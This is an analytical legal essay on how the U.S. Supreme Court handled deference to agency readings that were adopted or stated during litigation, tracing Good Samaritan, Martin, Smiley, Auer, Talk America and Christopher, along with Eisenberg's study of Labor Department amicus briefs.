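In Good Samaritan Hospital v. Shalala (1993), the Supreme Court heard a claim by six rural Nebraska hospitals whose costs had exceeded the Medicare limits between 1980 and 1984. They blamed the wage index, which ignored part-time employees, of whom they had more than the average hospital, and classed the hospitals as rural although they had to match the pay at nearby urban hospitals. They admitted that they did not qualify for any of the exceptions in the regulations, but argued that clause (ii) entitled them to reimbursement for every cost they could prove was reasonable, even above the limits.

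This time the hospitals argued for a broad reading of the clause, while the Secretary had returned to the position that it required only a year-end settlement of estimated payments against the amount due under the regulations. That reading again favored the government's finances, and the government was again asking for deference during a lawsuit.

The Secretary won six to three. Justice White, writing for the majority, found clause (ii) ambiguous in two places. The "aggregate reimbursement" could be the total of the estimated payments or the final amount due under the regulations. Congress had also not said what an "inadequate" or "excessive" reimbursement was to be compared with. Bowen did not resolve either point, because it had ruled out retroactive rules for hospitals in general, while both readings now before the Court involved adjustments for one hospital at a time.

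White deferred to the Secretary largely because of the regulations, which had provided for year-end settlements since the early days of Medicare and contained no procedure for the broader review that the hospitals wanted. Over the years the Secretary had also added exceptions to the cost limits, such as those for new hospitals, strikes and floods. These exceptions would make little sense if any hospital could already challenge any limit based on its own circumstances.

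At oral argument, the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that people closely involved in putting the statute together had drafted the original regulations and discussed them with Congress. The hospitals' lawyer replied that the Secretary had been misapplying the regulations, which promised to bring payments into line with actual costs, as her clients were asking.

The hospitals also objected that the Secretary kept changing position. The government had argued for the year-end reading in the earlier cases, for retroactive rulemaking in Bowen, and, after Bowen, for the year-end reading again. The Secretary blamed the lower courts, some of which had misread clause (ii) as letting hospitals recover more than the regulations allowed. The government had reasoned that if hospitals could reopen their accounts when Medicare had paid too little, it could do the same when Medicare had paid too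 much. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary could abandon a view that she believed rested on a legal mistake. In this case, where her reading was at least as plausible as the alternatives, the Court saw little reason not to defer to it.

The explanation is not entirely convincing. If the hospitals' lawyer in Bowen was right, the government had been defending the narrow reading in one court while issuing a rule that was valid only under the broad one. That looks more like fitting the reading to each lawsuit than an honest change of mind. But White did not have to rely on the government lawyers' account of their own consistency, because the regulations that had counted against the Secretary in 1988 now supported the Secretary's position. They dated from the 1960s, long before either dispute, and the government's position in Bowen had not repealed them.

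The hospitals' own reading might have hurt them. White observed that it would arguably have let the Secretary impose the revised wage index from Bowen on one hospital after another. At oral argument, one justice had wondered who would really win the lawsuit if the hospitals prevailed, and their lawyer conceded that the clause was "a two-edged sword".

Justice Souter dissented, joined by Justices Stevens and Scalia. He thought the statute plainly favored the hospitals, so the question of deference should never have come up. He did not criticize the Secretary for changing position or argue that the change should reduce the deference she received. The majority, as he described it, considered the two readings so evenly balanced that even slight deference could decide between them.

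In Souter's view, clause (ii) referred to the final amount that the Secretary's methods produced, and Congress had not mentioned estimates there. The Secretary's regulations did not require officials to use those methods when they estimated the payments. No amount is inadequate "in relation to itself", so he thought the final amount had to be judged inadequate or excessive against the hospital's actual reasonable costs. He also noted that another section of the Medicare Act already provided for correcting overpayments and underpayments, so the Secretary's reading made clause (ii) almost redundant. If Souter was right about the text, the Secretary should have lost even if the agency had interpreted it consistently since 1965.

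## Martin (1991) and Smiley (1996): readings prompted by a dispute that still earned deference

In Good Samaritan, the Secretary could rely on regulations much older than the lawsuit. In two other cases from the 1990s, the agency announced or adopted its reading during a dispute, and the Supreme Court still held that judges should defer to that reading if it was reasonable.

### One agency to enforce, another to judge

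Most regulatory agencies, like the Securities and Exchange Commission, write rules, enforce them and decide cases under them. Congress divided these powers in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Secretary of Labor writes and enforces workplace safety standards, chiefly through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). An employer that violates a standard may receive a citation (a formal charge) and a fine. If the employer contests the citation, the case goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), whose three members the President appoints with the Senate's consent. OSHRC (2020) describes itself as completely independent of OSHA. Either side can appeal its decisions to a federal court.

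CF&I Steel Corporation ran coke ovens that gave off carcinogenic vapors at a plant near Pueblo, Colorado. Workers had to wear respirators if emissions could exceed a set limit. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the company tested its respirators with banana oil, which a worker can smell only if the mask leaks. Twenty-eight employees smelled it, and the company sent them back to work in the same masks.

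An OSHA inspector cited CF&I under paragraph (g)(3) of the coke-oven standard, which required employers to "institute a respiratory protection program", and assessed a $10,000 penalty. The choice of paragraph was odd because (g)(4) expressly required employers to make sure that respirators fit. The inspector later acknowledged that he might have cited the wrong provision, but the Secretary never amended the citation.

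OSHRC vacated the citation in 1986. It read (g)(3) as requiring worker training, and reasoned that the Secretary's broader reading would make (g)(4) superfluous. The Tenth Circuit found the regulations ambiguous and OSHRC's reading reasonable, so it deferred to OSHRC without examining the Secretary's reading. Other appeals courts had divided on whether to defer to the Secretary or OSHRC.

In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (OSHRC) (1991), Justice Marshall wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that judges should follow the Secretary of Labor's reading if it was reasonable. The Secretary had written the standards and was better placed to reconstruct their purpose. The Secretary also saw far more workplaces than OSHRC, which saw only the small share of citations that employers contested. And Congress had wanted one official to answer for the whole program, which would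 be impossible if OSHRC could remake the standards by interpreting them. Marshall concluded that Congress had given OSHRC roughly the role of a reviewing court, plus the job of finding facts.

### Why the Secretary's position was not an afterthought

CF&I relied on Bowen to argue that a reading offered in a penalty case is a mere litigating position. It also argued that Congress had created OSHRC precisely to protect employers from biased prosecutors.

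Marshall replied that Bowen and Burlington Truck Lines concerned arguments that lawyers had first made in the reviewing court. The agency's proceedings were over by then, so the lawyers could not have been exercising power that Congress had delegated to the agency. But the Secretary's interpretation before OSHRC "is agency action, not a post hoc rationalization of it". Congress had told the Secretary to enforce the Act by issuing citations and defending them before OSHRC, so adopting a reading in doing so was as much an exercise of delegated power as issuing a new safety standard.

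This distinction depends on whether the agency is still doing the job Congress gave it. Who presents the reading doesn't matter, since the Secretary needs lawyers before OSHRC as well as in court. If the Secretary's lawyers had defended the citation on one reading before OSHRC and switched to another on appeal, Marshall's reasoning would not have supported deference to the new one.

Marshall took the worry about bias seriously but thought CF&I had exaggerated it, because OSHRC and the courts could still reject an unreasonable reading. The D.C. Circuit did so in *S.G. Loewendick & Sons v. Reich* (1995), setting aside a finding of liability and a fine because both rested on unreasonable interpretations of the safety regulations. Still, reasonableness is a lenient test, and he conceded that employers might have been slightly safer if OSHRC could substitute its own view.

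Hubbard doubts that *Martin* supports controlling deference beyond its own facts, because the case concerned a regulation and courts already deferred more to agencies' readings of regulations than of statutes. Hubbard also considers most of Marshall's discussion unnecessary to the decision, since the question was which agency's reading to prefer. That seems too dismissive of the passage on litigating positions. CF&I had argued that such positions deserved no deference, and the Court could hardly have told judges to defer to the Secretary without answering that argument.

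Hubbard has a better argument about the forum. An agency arguing before an independent tribunal, much like one arguing in court, has to persuade someone it does not control. By 2013, three federal appeals courts gave Chevron deference to statutory readings an agency had presented to a separate tribunal, while six gave them only persuasive weight. While Chevron was still in force, the D.C. Circuit (2020) held that OSHRC itself had to defer to the Secretary's reasonable reading of the 1970 Act. The dispute was over whether a rule on quick-drenching facilities applied to construction sites.

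### Notice and consistency

Marshall emphasized that the holding covered only the division of power under the 1970 Act, and Congress could divide power differently elsewhere. He added that an agency that first announces a reading in a citation may have trouble showing that it gave employers fair notice or thought the policy through. Courts could also check whether the reading was consistent with the Secretary's earlier guidelines and enforcement manuals.

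The Supreme Court left it to the Tenth Circuit to decide whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable, and the Tenth Circuit held that it was. It reasoned that a program is a plan for achieving some end, and that a plan for protecting workers' lungs has to include dealing with a mask that leaks. It expected some overlap between a paragraph on respirator programs and one on respirator use. The court held only that an employer that had run the test and found leaks had to correct them, and did not decide whether (g)(3) required employers to keep testing masks.

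Notice was a harder issue. The judges agreed with CF&I that employers should not have to guess what the Secretary intended, and acknowledged that the inspector, the administrative law judge, OSHRC and their own court had all read the two paragraphs differently. But CF&I lost because it had not needed to guess. OSHA had cited it under the same paragraph in 1977, and at the settlement conference that followed, an inspector explained that respirators should be fitted using banana oil or irritant smoke. The company's own training film told new employees they would get another respirator if they smelled the oil.

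CF&I had heard the Secretary's view of what a respirator program required in the 1977 dispute, before it received this citation. That is some evidence that the Secretary did not stretch (g)(3) to rescue a badly drafted charge, even though the inspector may have cited the wrong paragraph. The Supreme Court's rule does not depend on that history. A reasonable reading that the Secretary had devised for this very citation would also have earned deference, but CF&I would then have had a much stronger complaint about notice.

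The Tenth Circuit did not decide whether the violation was willful. In a November 1991 order, *CF & I Steel Corporation*, OSHRC sent that question and the amount of the penalty to an administrative law judge. By then CF&I was bankrupt and had not run the ovens for seven years.

### A rule about late fees

In *Martin* the agency with the contested reading was also the prosecutor, but in the Supreme Court's *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996) the agency was not a party. Barbara Smiley, who lived in California, had two credit cards from a Citibank company in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. On one card, the bank charged $15 for each month in which her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. South Dakota allowed such fees, but Smiley believed that California did not, and in 1992 she sued on behalf of California cardholders.

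The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge "interest at the rate allowed by the laws of the State" where it is located. The Supreme Court had held in 1978 that a bank may charge its home state's rate to cardholders who live elsewhere, even if their own states set a lower limit. So if a late fee was "interest", South Dakota law governed and Smiley lost. The California courts ruled for the bank, but the New Jersey Supreme Court decided the same question the other way.

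The Comptroller of the Currency, the bank regulator whose lawyers had lost in Camp, supported the banks as an amicus in both state supreme courts. On March 3, 1995, after the trial court had dismissed Smiley's suit, he proposed a regulation that defined interest to include late fees. He adopted it on February 9, 1996, after the California Supreme Court had ruled and less than eleven weeks before the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument.

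Smiley objected that the regulation came more than a century after the statute and seemed to be a product of this litigation and similar suits. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the delay did not matter under Chevron, because deference rested on Congress's delegation to the agency, not on any special knowledge the agency might have of what Congress meant in 1864.

He then explained that the kind of position the Court had rejected in Bowen was suspect in its "deliberateness" and perhaps in its authority. Neither doubt applied to a "full-dress regulation" that the Comptroller himself had issued after inviting public comment, a procedure designed to make agencies deliberate. It was therefore "irrelevant" that litigation had revealed the need for the rule. The Court upheld the definition as reasonable, without deciding whether it was the best one.

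### Did the Comptroller adopt the rule only to win?

Lawsuits often reveal that a statute is unclear, and an agency that responds by clarifying it is doing its job. A reading that an agency adopts only to win is different, because nobody at the agency would want it once the case was over. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that the late-fee rule was not adopted only to win.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* traces the Comptroller's view to 1955, when a deputy told an inquirer that national banks in Pennsylvania could collect the late charges that Pennsylvania law allowed. It also cites letters from 1988, 1992 and 1995. Smiley cited a 1964 letter in which the Comptroller described late charges as something not properly called interest. She also argued that the 1988 letter supported her, because it seemed to leave the meaning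 of "interest" to each state. Scalia doubted that either of her letters had established official policy, and he noted that they contradicted each other. He thought the contradiction showed, if anything, that the Comptroller had good reason to settle the matter in a regulation.

The content of the rule is better evidence that the Comptroller was not only trying to win this case. The rule excluded appraisal fees, document fees and the cost of credit reports from the usual meaning of interest, while Citibank, according to Smiley's lawyer, was arguing for a definition that took in all lending charges. Winning did not require those exclusions, and they would continue to limit what banks could call interest after the case ended.

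At oral argument in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N.A.* (1996), Smiley's lawyer argued that the Comptroller's line was arbitrary. He complained that the Comptroller had offered no economic study or analysis of how the fees worked and had simply adopted what lower courts were saying. One justice joked that the Comptroller's reason was "I think the banks want this." The Supreme Court still found a rational basis for the line in the difference between fees that cover specific expenses, such as an appraisal, and fees charged for making the loan or because the borrower defaults.

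### Can an agency just issue a rule in time?

If courts defer to a regulation but not to a brief, an agency worried about a lawsuit can put its lawyers' argument through public comment and adopt it as a regulation. *Smiley* is close to an example. When the Comptroller adopted the rule, he said it reflected the position he had taken in his amicus briefs. The Court relied on the procedure without investigating his motives, and an agency can follow that procedure whatever its motives.

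But the procedure has drawbacks for an agency that only wants to win its case. The late-fee rule took eleven months, and a court may well rule before the agency finishes. Opponents can comment, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency changes its position without explanation or ignores people who reasonably relied on the old one. The agency must also follow the rule in every later case. And the responsible official has to adopt the reading openly, which the Comptroller in Camp had not done.

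Under Chenery, a new rule cannot save an order that the agency has already issued, and under Bowen, the agency cannot make the rule retroactive unless Congress has expressly allowed it.

The objection is strongest when an agency intervenes in a dispute between other parties, because it then has no order of its own for a court to review. The Comptroller's 1996 rule settled the legality of fees that Citibank had charged years earlier. Smiley argued that this made the rule retroactive, but only in a four-line footnote on the last page of her reply brief. Scalia replied, also in a footnote, that the point might have had substance if the rule had replaced an earlier agency interpretation, but that it would be absurd to ignore the agency's current view where it had given no clear guidance before.

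That is a sensible answer if the court would otherwise have to guess at the agency's view. It is less reassuring to a cardholder who sued while the question was open and then saw an agency that sided with her opponent settle it. Public comment may not help her much either, since an agency that has already argued for a reading in two state supreme courts is unlikely to abandon it. If her case had reached the justices a year earlier, they would have had only a proposed rule, some inconsistent letters and the Comptroller's amicus position, and *Smiley* does not settle whether those would have been enough to earn deference.

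## Auer v. Robbins (1997): deference to a reading stated in an amicus brief

Less than a year after it heard *Smiley*, the Court deferred to a reading that the agency had stated only in an amicus brief rather than in a new regulation. This time the agency was interpreting its own regulation instead of a statute.

### The sergeants' overtime

In 1988 a group of St. Louis police sergeants and a lieutenant sued the city's Board of Police Commissioners for overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act does not require overtime pay for "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional" employees, and Congress left it to the Secretary of Labor to define those categories. Under the Secretary's regulations, an exempt employee had to receive a salary, meaning a fixed amount each pay period that was not "subject to reduction" because of the quantity or quality of the employee's work.

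The Secretary understood this to rule out docking pay as punishment, except for breaches of major safety rules. The theory was that employers discipline real executives by firing, demoting or reassigning them rather than by taking away a day's wages. So if the officers' pay was "subject to" disciplinary deductions, they were not exempt and the Board owed them overtime.

The department's manual, which applied to everyone from patrol officers up, listed 58 violations and the penalties for each, which sometimes included loss of pay. But the officers could prove only one actual deduction, from a sergeant named Guzy who had broken a rule about where officers could live and had accepted the lost pay to avoid dismissal. They argued that the manual was enough, because it put their pay at risk even if no deductions were made. Two appeals courts required actual deductions, five had rejected that requirement,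 and another imposed it only when the employer's policy was unclear.

The Supreme Court asked the Secretary for his view, and he took a middle position in his brief. He argued that pay is "subject to" deductions if an employer can make them "as a practical matter", meaning that it regularly makes them or has a policy that creates a "significant likelihood" of them. The St. Louis manual did not create that likelihood because it also covered patrol officers, who had no exemption to lose, and the penalties involving pay might have been meant only for them. This reasoning would not have applied to a manual written only for sergeants. Guzy's case was too unusual to show a regular practice of making deductions.

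### Why a brief was enough

Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), accepted this reading, and the officers lost. He applied the deferential rule for regulations that the Court had adopted in 1945, and the Secretary's reading easily met it. One dictionary defined "subject to" as "prone" and gave the example of a child who is subject to colds, which implies more than that the child could catch one.

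The officers objected that the reading had come to the Court in a legal brief. Scalia replied that this did not rule out deference "in the circumstances of this case". The Secretary was not defending a past action of his own, as the agency in Bowen had been, and there was no reason to suspect that the brief did not reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment". The second point works as a presumption, since the Secretary did not have to show how he had arrived at the reading and the officers had to give the Court some reason to doubt it.

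They also relied on an old principle that courts should read exemptions from the wage law narrowly, against the employer. Scalia thought this principle limited judges, not the Secretary, who could have written the regulation as broadly as the statute allowed.

It is not entirely clear how new the reading was. The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Auer et al. v. Robbins et al* (1997) describes it as "not a position adopted in response to litigation", which goes further than anything Scalia wrote. The transcript of the oral argument, the Supreme Court's *Francis Bernard Auer, et al. v. David A. Robbins, et al* (1996), offers some support for the summary. One justice mentioned letters from the Labor Department saying that a whole class of employees lost the exemption only if the employer regularly made improper deductions. The officers' lawyer answered that there was only one such letter.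 He had attached Labor Department briefs going back to 1981, and acknowledged that the Department's position had developed somewhat over that time.

Eisenberg, in *Regulation by Amicus* (2013), considers the reading long established. She notes that the government had advised the Court not to take the case because it considered the law settled, and she thinks the Secretary would have won even if the Court had given the reading only persuasive weight. The appeals courts were so divided that "settled" is an exaggeration, but the Secretary does not seem to have devised the reading for this case.

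A smaller issue in the case depended much more on the brief. The regulations let an employer restore an employee's exempt status by paying back an improper deduction, but set no deadline. The Board had still not repaid Guzy, and the officers argued it was too late. Scalia noted that, according to the brief, the Secretary did not require immediate payment. He ruled for the Board on that point without citing any earlier letter or practice.

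### Auer and Bowen side by side

| | *Bowen* (1988) | *Auer* (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in dispute | A clause of the Medicare statute | The Labor Department's own regulation |
| Agency's role | Party | Amicus, at the Court's request |
| Past action that depended on the reading | A rule used to take back over $2 million | None |
| Earlier position | The opposite, in earlier lawsuits | No clear contradiction |
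| Fit with the text | The Court found that the text ruled the reading out | The Court found that the text "comfortably" allowed it |

The first difference explains why the Secretary's reading could control the outcome, but not why the Court accepted a reading stated in a brief. Courts had deferred to agencies' readings of their own regulations for half a century. If that difference were enough, an agency could rescue a defective order by having its lawyers devise a new reading of one of its regulations, and Scalia cited *Bowen* to distinguish *Auer* from that kind of case.

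The absence of any past action to defend matters more, but Scalia slightly overstated it. The Board had also attacked the regulation itself, arguing that police forces need to be able to dock pay and that the Secretary should have reconsidered the rule before applying it to public employees. The Court upheld the regulation under *Chevron*, and the Secretary did not need his reading of "subject to" to win on that issue. Still, a mild reading made the regulation less burdensome for public employers, who were then facing many lawsuits over it.

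The government also had an interest in who won. Its lawyer told the justices that they should affirm the judgment for the Board. The United States was also a very large employer, and a broad reading of "subject to" could have led to claims against it. The justices asked about the federal personnel office, which did not follow the salary test for federal employees, and about a federal regulation that allowed suspensions of 14 days or less.

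But there is good evidence that the Secretary had not picked a side and then found a reading to suit it. He rejected the officers' argument, but he also rejected the requirement of actual deductions that the appeals court had used to rule for the Board. His test would help employees elsewhere whose employers had clearer policies. And according to Eisenberg, the Labor Department had supported an employer in a wage case only twice before.

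The argument from *Camp* that Congress delegated authority to the official and not to the lawyers applies to the amicus brief in *Auer* as well, since lawyers wrote it. The Court wanted an express administrative position in *Camp*, but in *Auer* it presumed that the lawyers were stating the Secretary's view. That presumption is reasonable when the agency has no order to defend and has not contradicted itself. These two conditions explain most of the result, and amicus status matters mainly as a sign that the first is met. An agency with no order to defend may still want to change policy, though, and a private lawsuit gives it an opportunity.

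### The Labor Department's briefs from Roosevelt to Obama

Eisenberg studied how the Labor Department used that opportunity. She tried to collect every amicus brief the Department filed under the Fair Labor Standards Act from 1938 through 2012, using its website and library, legal databases and a freedom of information request. She found 324 cases and coded each on 25 variables, including which side the Department supported, what kind of deference it asked for and who won. For 22 cases, the brief had disappeared and she had only the court's decision. She believes the collection is complete from the Clinton administration onward.

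More than half of the briefs date from the Roosevelt and Truman administrations, when the Department was trying to establish what the new Act covered. Filings then fell sharply. The Reagan administration filed seven in eight years and George H. W. Bush's filed four. The number rose to 22 under Clinton, 23 under George W. Bush and 43 in Obama's first term.

Courts agreed with the Department's position in 185 of the 281 cases that Eisenberg could score, or 66 percent. The rate was similar in the Supreme Court (64 percent) and the federal appeals courts (65 percent), and higher in the federal district courts (76 percent), though that last figure covers only 17 cases. The Clinton administration won 65 percent of the time, the Bush administration 74 percent and the Obama administration 56 percent.

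These figures do not show that deference won the cases. The Department can choose which lawsuits to join, and it may often have been right about the law. Courts mentioned no principle of deference in more than 80 percent of the cases where they agreed with the Department. Eisenberg acknowledges that one cannot be sure the judges relied on the briefs or even read them. When the Department asked for *Auer* deference, it won only 8 of 17 cases, but it may have asked for it where it expected to need it most.

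Eisenberg writes that *Auer* led to a "jubilee" of amicus briefs. The totals support this only weakly, because the Bush administration filed only one more brief than Clinton's, and the big increase came more than a decade after the decision. The Department's requests to courts changed sooner. Before Clinton, its lawyers usually asked courts to give its views great weight and sometimes added that those views were not binding. The Clinton administration requested some form of deference in 12 of its 22 briefs, and the Bush administration in 18 of 23.

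The Department also began to change sides. Ten of the Bush administration's briefs supported employers, twelve supported employees, and one supported the employer on one issue and the employee on another. Eisenberg describes a pattern in which an employer lost in court, the Department sent a trade group a letter favoring the employer's position, and its lawyers then asked judges to defer to the letter. In a case about car dealerships, the Department issued the letter three days after an employee won in the trial court. The appeals court ruled for the employers without saying whether it was deferring to the letter. In a case about the time meatpackers spend putting on protective gear, the Department issued a letter withdrawing three earlier ones eight months after the company lost. The same appeals court refused to defer to the new letter because it contradicted the old ones.

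*Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007) concerned overtime for home care workers employed by outside companies. One Department of Labor regulation exempted these workers and another seemed to cover them. After an appeals court ruled for the workers, the Department wrote an internal memorandum defending the exemption. The Supreme Court unanimously deferred to the memorandum, citing *Auer*, even though the Department had written it in response to the lawsuit and had previously taken the opposite view. But the Department was also relying on the exempting regulation itself, which was older than the case.

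The Obama administration reversed some of these positions. In a 2012 case, also about protective clothing, Judge Richard Posner refused to follow what he called the Department's "gyrating" views. He thought it would make "a travesty of the principle of deference" if workers won under Democratic presidents and employers under Republican ones.

A defender of deference could answer that a new administration is entitled to change policy, and that *Chevron* itself treated political accountability as a reason to defer. That is a good argument for deferring to a regulation, but a weaker one for deferring to an amicus brief. When the Bush administration proposed new overtime rules, it received more than 75,000 comments and a threat from Congress to withhold funds, and it had to compromise. Its lawyers could file an amicus brief without any of this, and the brief could affect what an employer owed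 for work already done.

### Chase Bank and Talk America

In 2011 the Court deferred to two more agencies that had stated their readings in briefs. *Chase Bank USA, N. A. v. McCoy* concerned a credit card agreement that let the bank raise a customer's interest rate, up to a stated maximum, if the customer missed a payment to Chase or any other creditor. James McCoy alleged that Chase had raised his rate retroactively and told him only afterwards. A Federal Reserve Board regulation required notice whenever certain terms of an account changed, but it left unclear whether a bank changed a term by using a power the agreement already gave it.

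At the Court's invitation, the Board said in an amicus brief that Chase had not needed to notify McCoy. Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court, found the regulation ambiguous and deferred to the Board. She saw no reason to think the brief was a post hoc rationalization, because the Board was not a party.

That reason is not enough by itself, because the government had taken the bank's side. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the Department of Justice asked the Court to vacate the ruling against Chase. The regulation's history is better evidence. In 2004, while considering whether to revise the rule, the Board described it much as it later did in the brief, although the appeals court in McCoy's case thought the 2004 description favored neither side. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Board had replaced the rule with one that required 45 days'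 notice, so its reading of the old rule did nothing to advance its current policy.

The Supreme Court's *Talk America, Inc. v. Michigan Bell Telephone Co.* (2011) was a harder case because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) admitted that its reading was new. Federal law requires established local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with competitors. The dispute was over the cables that link the two companies' networks. Competitors could once lease these cables for any purpose at a cost-based price. The FCC ended that right in 2003 and confirmed the change in 2005, but noted in both orders that it was not changing a separate duty to connect the two networks so that customers could call each other. AT&T then raised its prices for the cables, regardless of how they were used. In an amicus brief, the FCC argued that the separate duty still required AT&T to charge a cost-based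 price for cables used to connect calls.

Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that "novelty alone is not a reason to refuse deference". The FCC had explained that nobody needed an answer before 2003, because competitors could get the same cables at the same price under the broader right. The Secretary's reading in *Bowen* had also been new, but he had no such explanation and had argued the opposite in other cases.

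AT&T's lawyer called the brief a "rear guard effort" to keep low prices that the FCC could no longer require. The suspicion was fair because courts had twice struck down the FCC's attempts to make companies share more of their networks. Thomas answered that no court had made the FCC give up cost-based prices for these cables. The FCC had given them up on a theory of its own, and its orders did not rule out the duty it now described.

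The FCC was explaining its own orders, so it had more at stake than the Secretary of Labor had in *Auer*. But a Michigan state commission had made the decision under review, and the FCC did not need the reading to defend anything it had done itself. The government's lawyers, joined by the FCC's own, also assured the justices that the brief reflected the FCC's considered view, and the Court accepted their assurance.

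### Does Auer reward vague rules?

Scalia agreed with the result in *Talk America*, but he wrote in a concurrence that he had begun to doubt the doctrine named after his own opinion in *Auer*, which he had earlier accepted "uncritically". He thought the FCC had the better reading even without deference, because one paragraph of its order would have had no purpose if AT&T was right.

Scalia worried that if courts accept any reasonable meaning an agency later chooses for its regulation, the agency has a reason to write vaguely and settle the details afterwards, when it can see whom they affect. Congress gives power away when it passes a vague statute, because someone else will decide what the statute means, but an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps that power for itself. People then cannot tell from the regulation what they have to do, even though informing them is much of its purpose.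 Scalia also objected on principle to letting the same body write a law and interpret it. He credited the fullest account of the problem to a 1996 article by the law professor John Manning, published some months before *Auer*.

Defenders of the doctrine doubt that agencies write vague regulations on purpose. A vague regulation is hard for an agency's own staff to enforce, and companies that want to comply will keep asking what it means. The next administration can also read it differently, as the Labor Department's changes of side show. Much vagueness is accidental. The salary test dates from 1940, long before the wage law covered police officers, and the FCC's regulations left open a question that had not yet come up.

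Scalia conceded that deference makes judges' work easier and gives the whole country one answer. Before *Auer*, for example, the appeals courts had given several different answers about the same two words, and the Secretary's brief replaced those answers with a single test.

There is little evidence that deference gives agencies an incentive to write vague regulations. Eisenberg counted briefs and results but did not measure how clearly the Department wrote its regulations, and the agency does not appear to have been vague on purpose in *Auer* or the two cases from 2011. Scalia's point about notice is stronger, because it holds even if the vagueness was accidental. The Secretary's reading in *Auer* spared employers large, unexpected overtime bills. If he had read "subject to" the other way and the Court had deferred, public employers with similar manuals could have owed years of back pay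 because of a brief. The Court later limited *Auer* in *Christopher* and *Kisor*, partly to address that danger.

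## Christopher (2012) and Kisor (2019): limits on deference to readings in briefs

The public employers in *Auer* avoided liability for overtime, but drug companies faced that risk in 2009, when the Labor Department argued in an uninvited amicus brief that they owed overtime to a large group of employees who had never received it. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices declined to defer to the Department, although four agreed with its conclusion.

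### The drug representatives

Patients need a doctor's prescription to buy many drugs, so drug companies direct much of their marketing at doctors. Their sales representatives, known as detailers, visit doctors, discuss the company's products and try to get a nonbinding promise to prescribe them in appropriate cases. The job had existed in much the same form since at least the 1950s, and the industry had come to employ more than 90,000 detailers.

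Michael Christopher and Frank Buchanan did this work for SmithKline Beecham for about four years, starting in 2003. Each spent about 40 hours a week visiting doctors and another 10 to 20 on events, phone calls and other tasks. Christopher earned about $72,000 a year on average, and Buchanan about $76,000. Their pay included incentives linked to how well their drugs sold, but no overtime.

The company relied on the wage law's exemption for anyone employed "in the capacity of outside salesman", a term Congress left the Labor Department to define. Under the Department's regulations, the exemption covered employees who worked away from the employer's premises and whose main duty was "making sales". The regulations borrowed the statute's definition of a sale, which includes a "consignment for sale" and any "other disposition". Employees who only promoted someone else's sales were not exempt. A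 detailer is hard to classify under these rules because the doctor buys nothing and the pharmacy orders the drug through other people.

The Department had never taken a drug company to court over detailers. Its only direct statement about their status seems to have been a 1945 letter, which tentatively placed them under a different exemption, for administrative employees. In its 2009 brief to the Second Circuit, it argued that a sale requires "a consummated transaction directly involving the employee". The Second Circuit deferred to this reading, but the Ninth Circuit refused to do so after receiving a similar brief in Christopher's case.

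After the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the conflict, the Department changed its reason for concluding that detailers were owed overtime. It now argued that an employee makes a sale only if he "actually transfers title" to the goods. At oral argument, its lawyer suggested that handing over possession might also be enough if title was to follow.

Justice Alito, who wrote for the majority, suspected that the Department had dropped the first test because it was too vague. The test might even have helped the company, since a detailer and a doctor who reach an agreement have arguably consummated a transaction.

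### Liability for work already done

The Department had a fairly strong claim to deference under *Auer*, because it was not a party and had no order of its own to defend. Alito accepted that courts ordinarily defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, even one in a brief. He refused to defer here mainly because the two men were using a reading from 2009 to claim back pay for work they had finished by 2007, which exposed their former employer to "potentially massive liability".

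Alito relied on the principle that an agency should give people fair warning of what a regulation requires before anyone holds them liable for breaking it. He cited several appeals court decisions, including one Scalia wrote as an appeals judge in 1986. Many of those cases concerned penalties for breaking safety rules, and the Court had also mentioned notice in that setting in *Martin*. Alito applied the principle to a private lawsuit over wages.

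Justice Alito thought the text had given the industry no clear warning. A doctor's promise could reasonably count as an "other disposition", and the Department's own guidance, going back to 1940, required only that an employee "in some sense" make a sale. But he gave more weight to the Department's long inaction. He acknowledged that agencies have many reasons for not pursuing possible violations, but the detailers' work was well known and had hardly changed in decades, and he saw no plausible explanation except that the Department had accepted the industry's practice.

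That last step is questionable, because the Department may have had more urgent cases than those of well-paid salespeople. But for fair warning, the reason for the silence matters less than how it looked from outside. A company that had gone decades without a complaint had little reason to change how it paid its staff.

Unfair surprise is a different objection from the one in *Bowen*, where the justices doubted that the agency had really adopted the reading its lawyers offered. An agency can adopt a reading sincerely, after careful study and with nothing to gain, and still surprise people by applying it to past conduct.

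Alito distinguished between expecting companies to follow a reading once the agency has announced it and requiring them to "divine" it in advance. An employer that kept refusing overtime after 2009 could hardly have claimed surprise. If surprise had been the only problem, the Department's reading might have controlled claims about work done after that. The Court did not have to consider that possibility because it interpreted the regulations for itself.

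### Why the reading failed on its merits

The Department could still claim persuasive weight under *Skidmore*, but the majority found its reading "quite unpersuasive". The Department had announced its view in briefs, so the public had no chance to comment. The theory that emerged from its own deliberations had also lasted less than three years.

The new test also conflicted with the statute. Someone who consigns goods to a shop keeps title until the shop finds a buyer, yet Congress had listed consignment as a kind of sale. The Department pointed to a regulation under which sales "include the transfer of title". Alito answered that saying what sales include does not establish what every sale requires, and that the next sentence of the same regulation mentioned consignments.

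Christopher and Buchanan suggested that the Court could ignore the argument about title and defer to the Department's view that detailers only promote drugs. But promotion is exempt if it supports the employee's own sales. This argument therefore still depended on whether the two men made any sales, which the Department had tried to answer with its title test, so it failed too.

The company won five to four. The majority gave its own reading of "other disposition", which covers any arrangement that amounts to a sale in a particular industry. The law prevents drug companies from selling in the ordinary way, and a doctor's promise is the most a detailer can obtain. Alito added that these men had the training, independence and incentive pay of salesmen.

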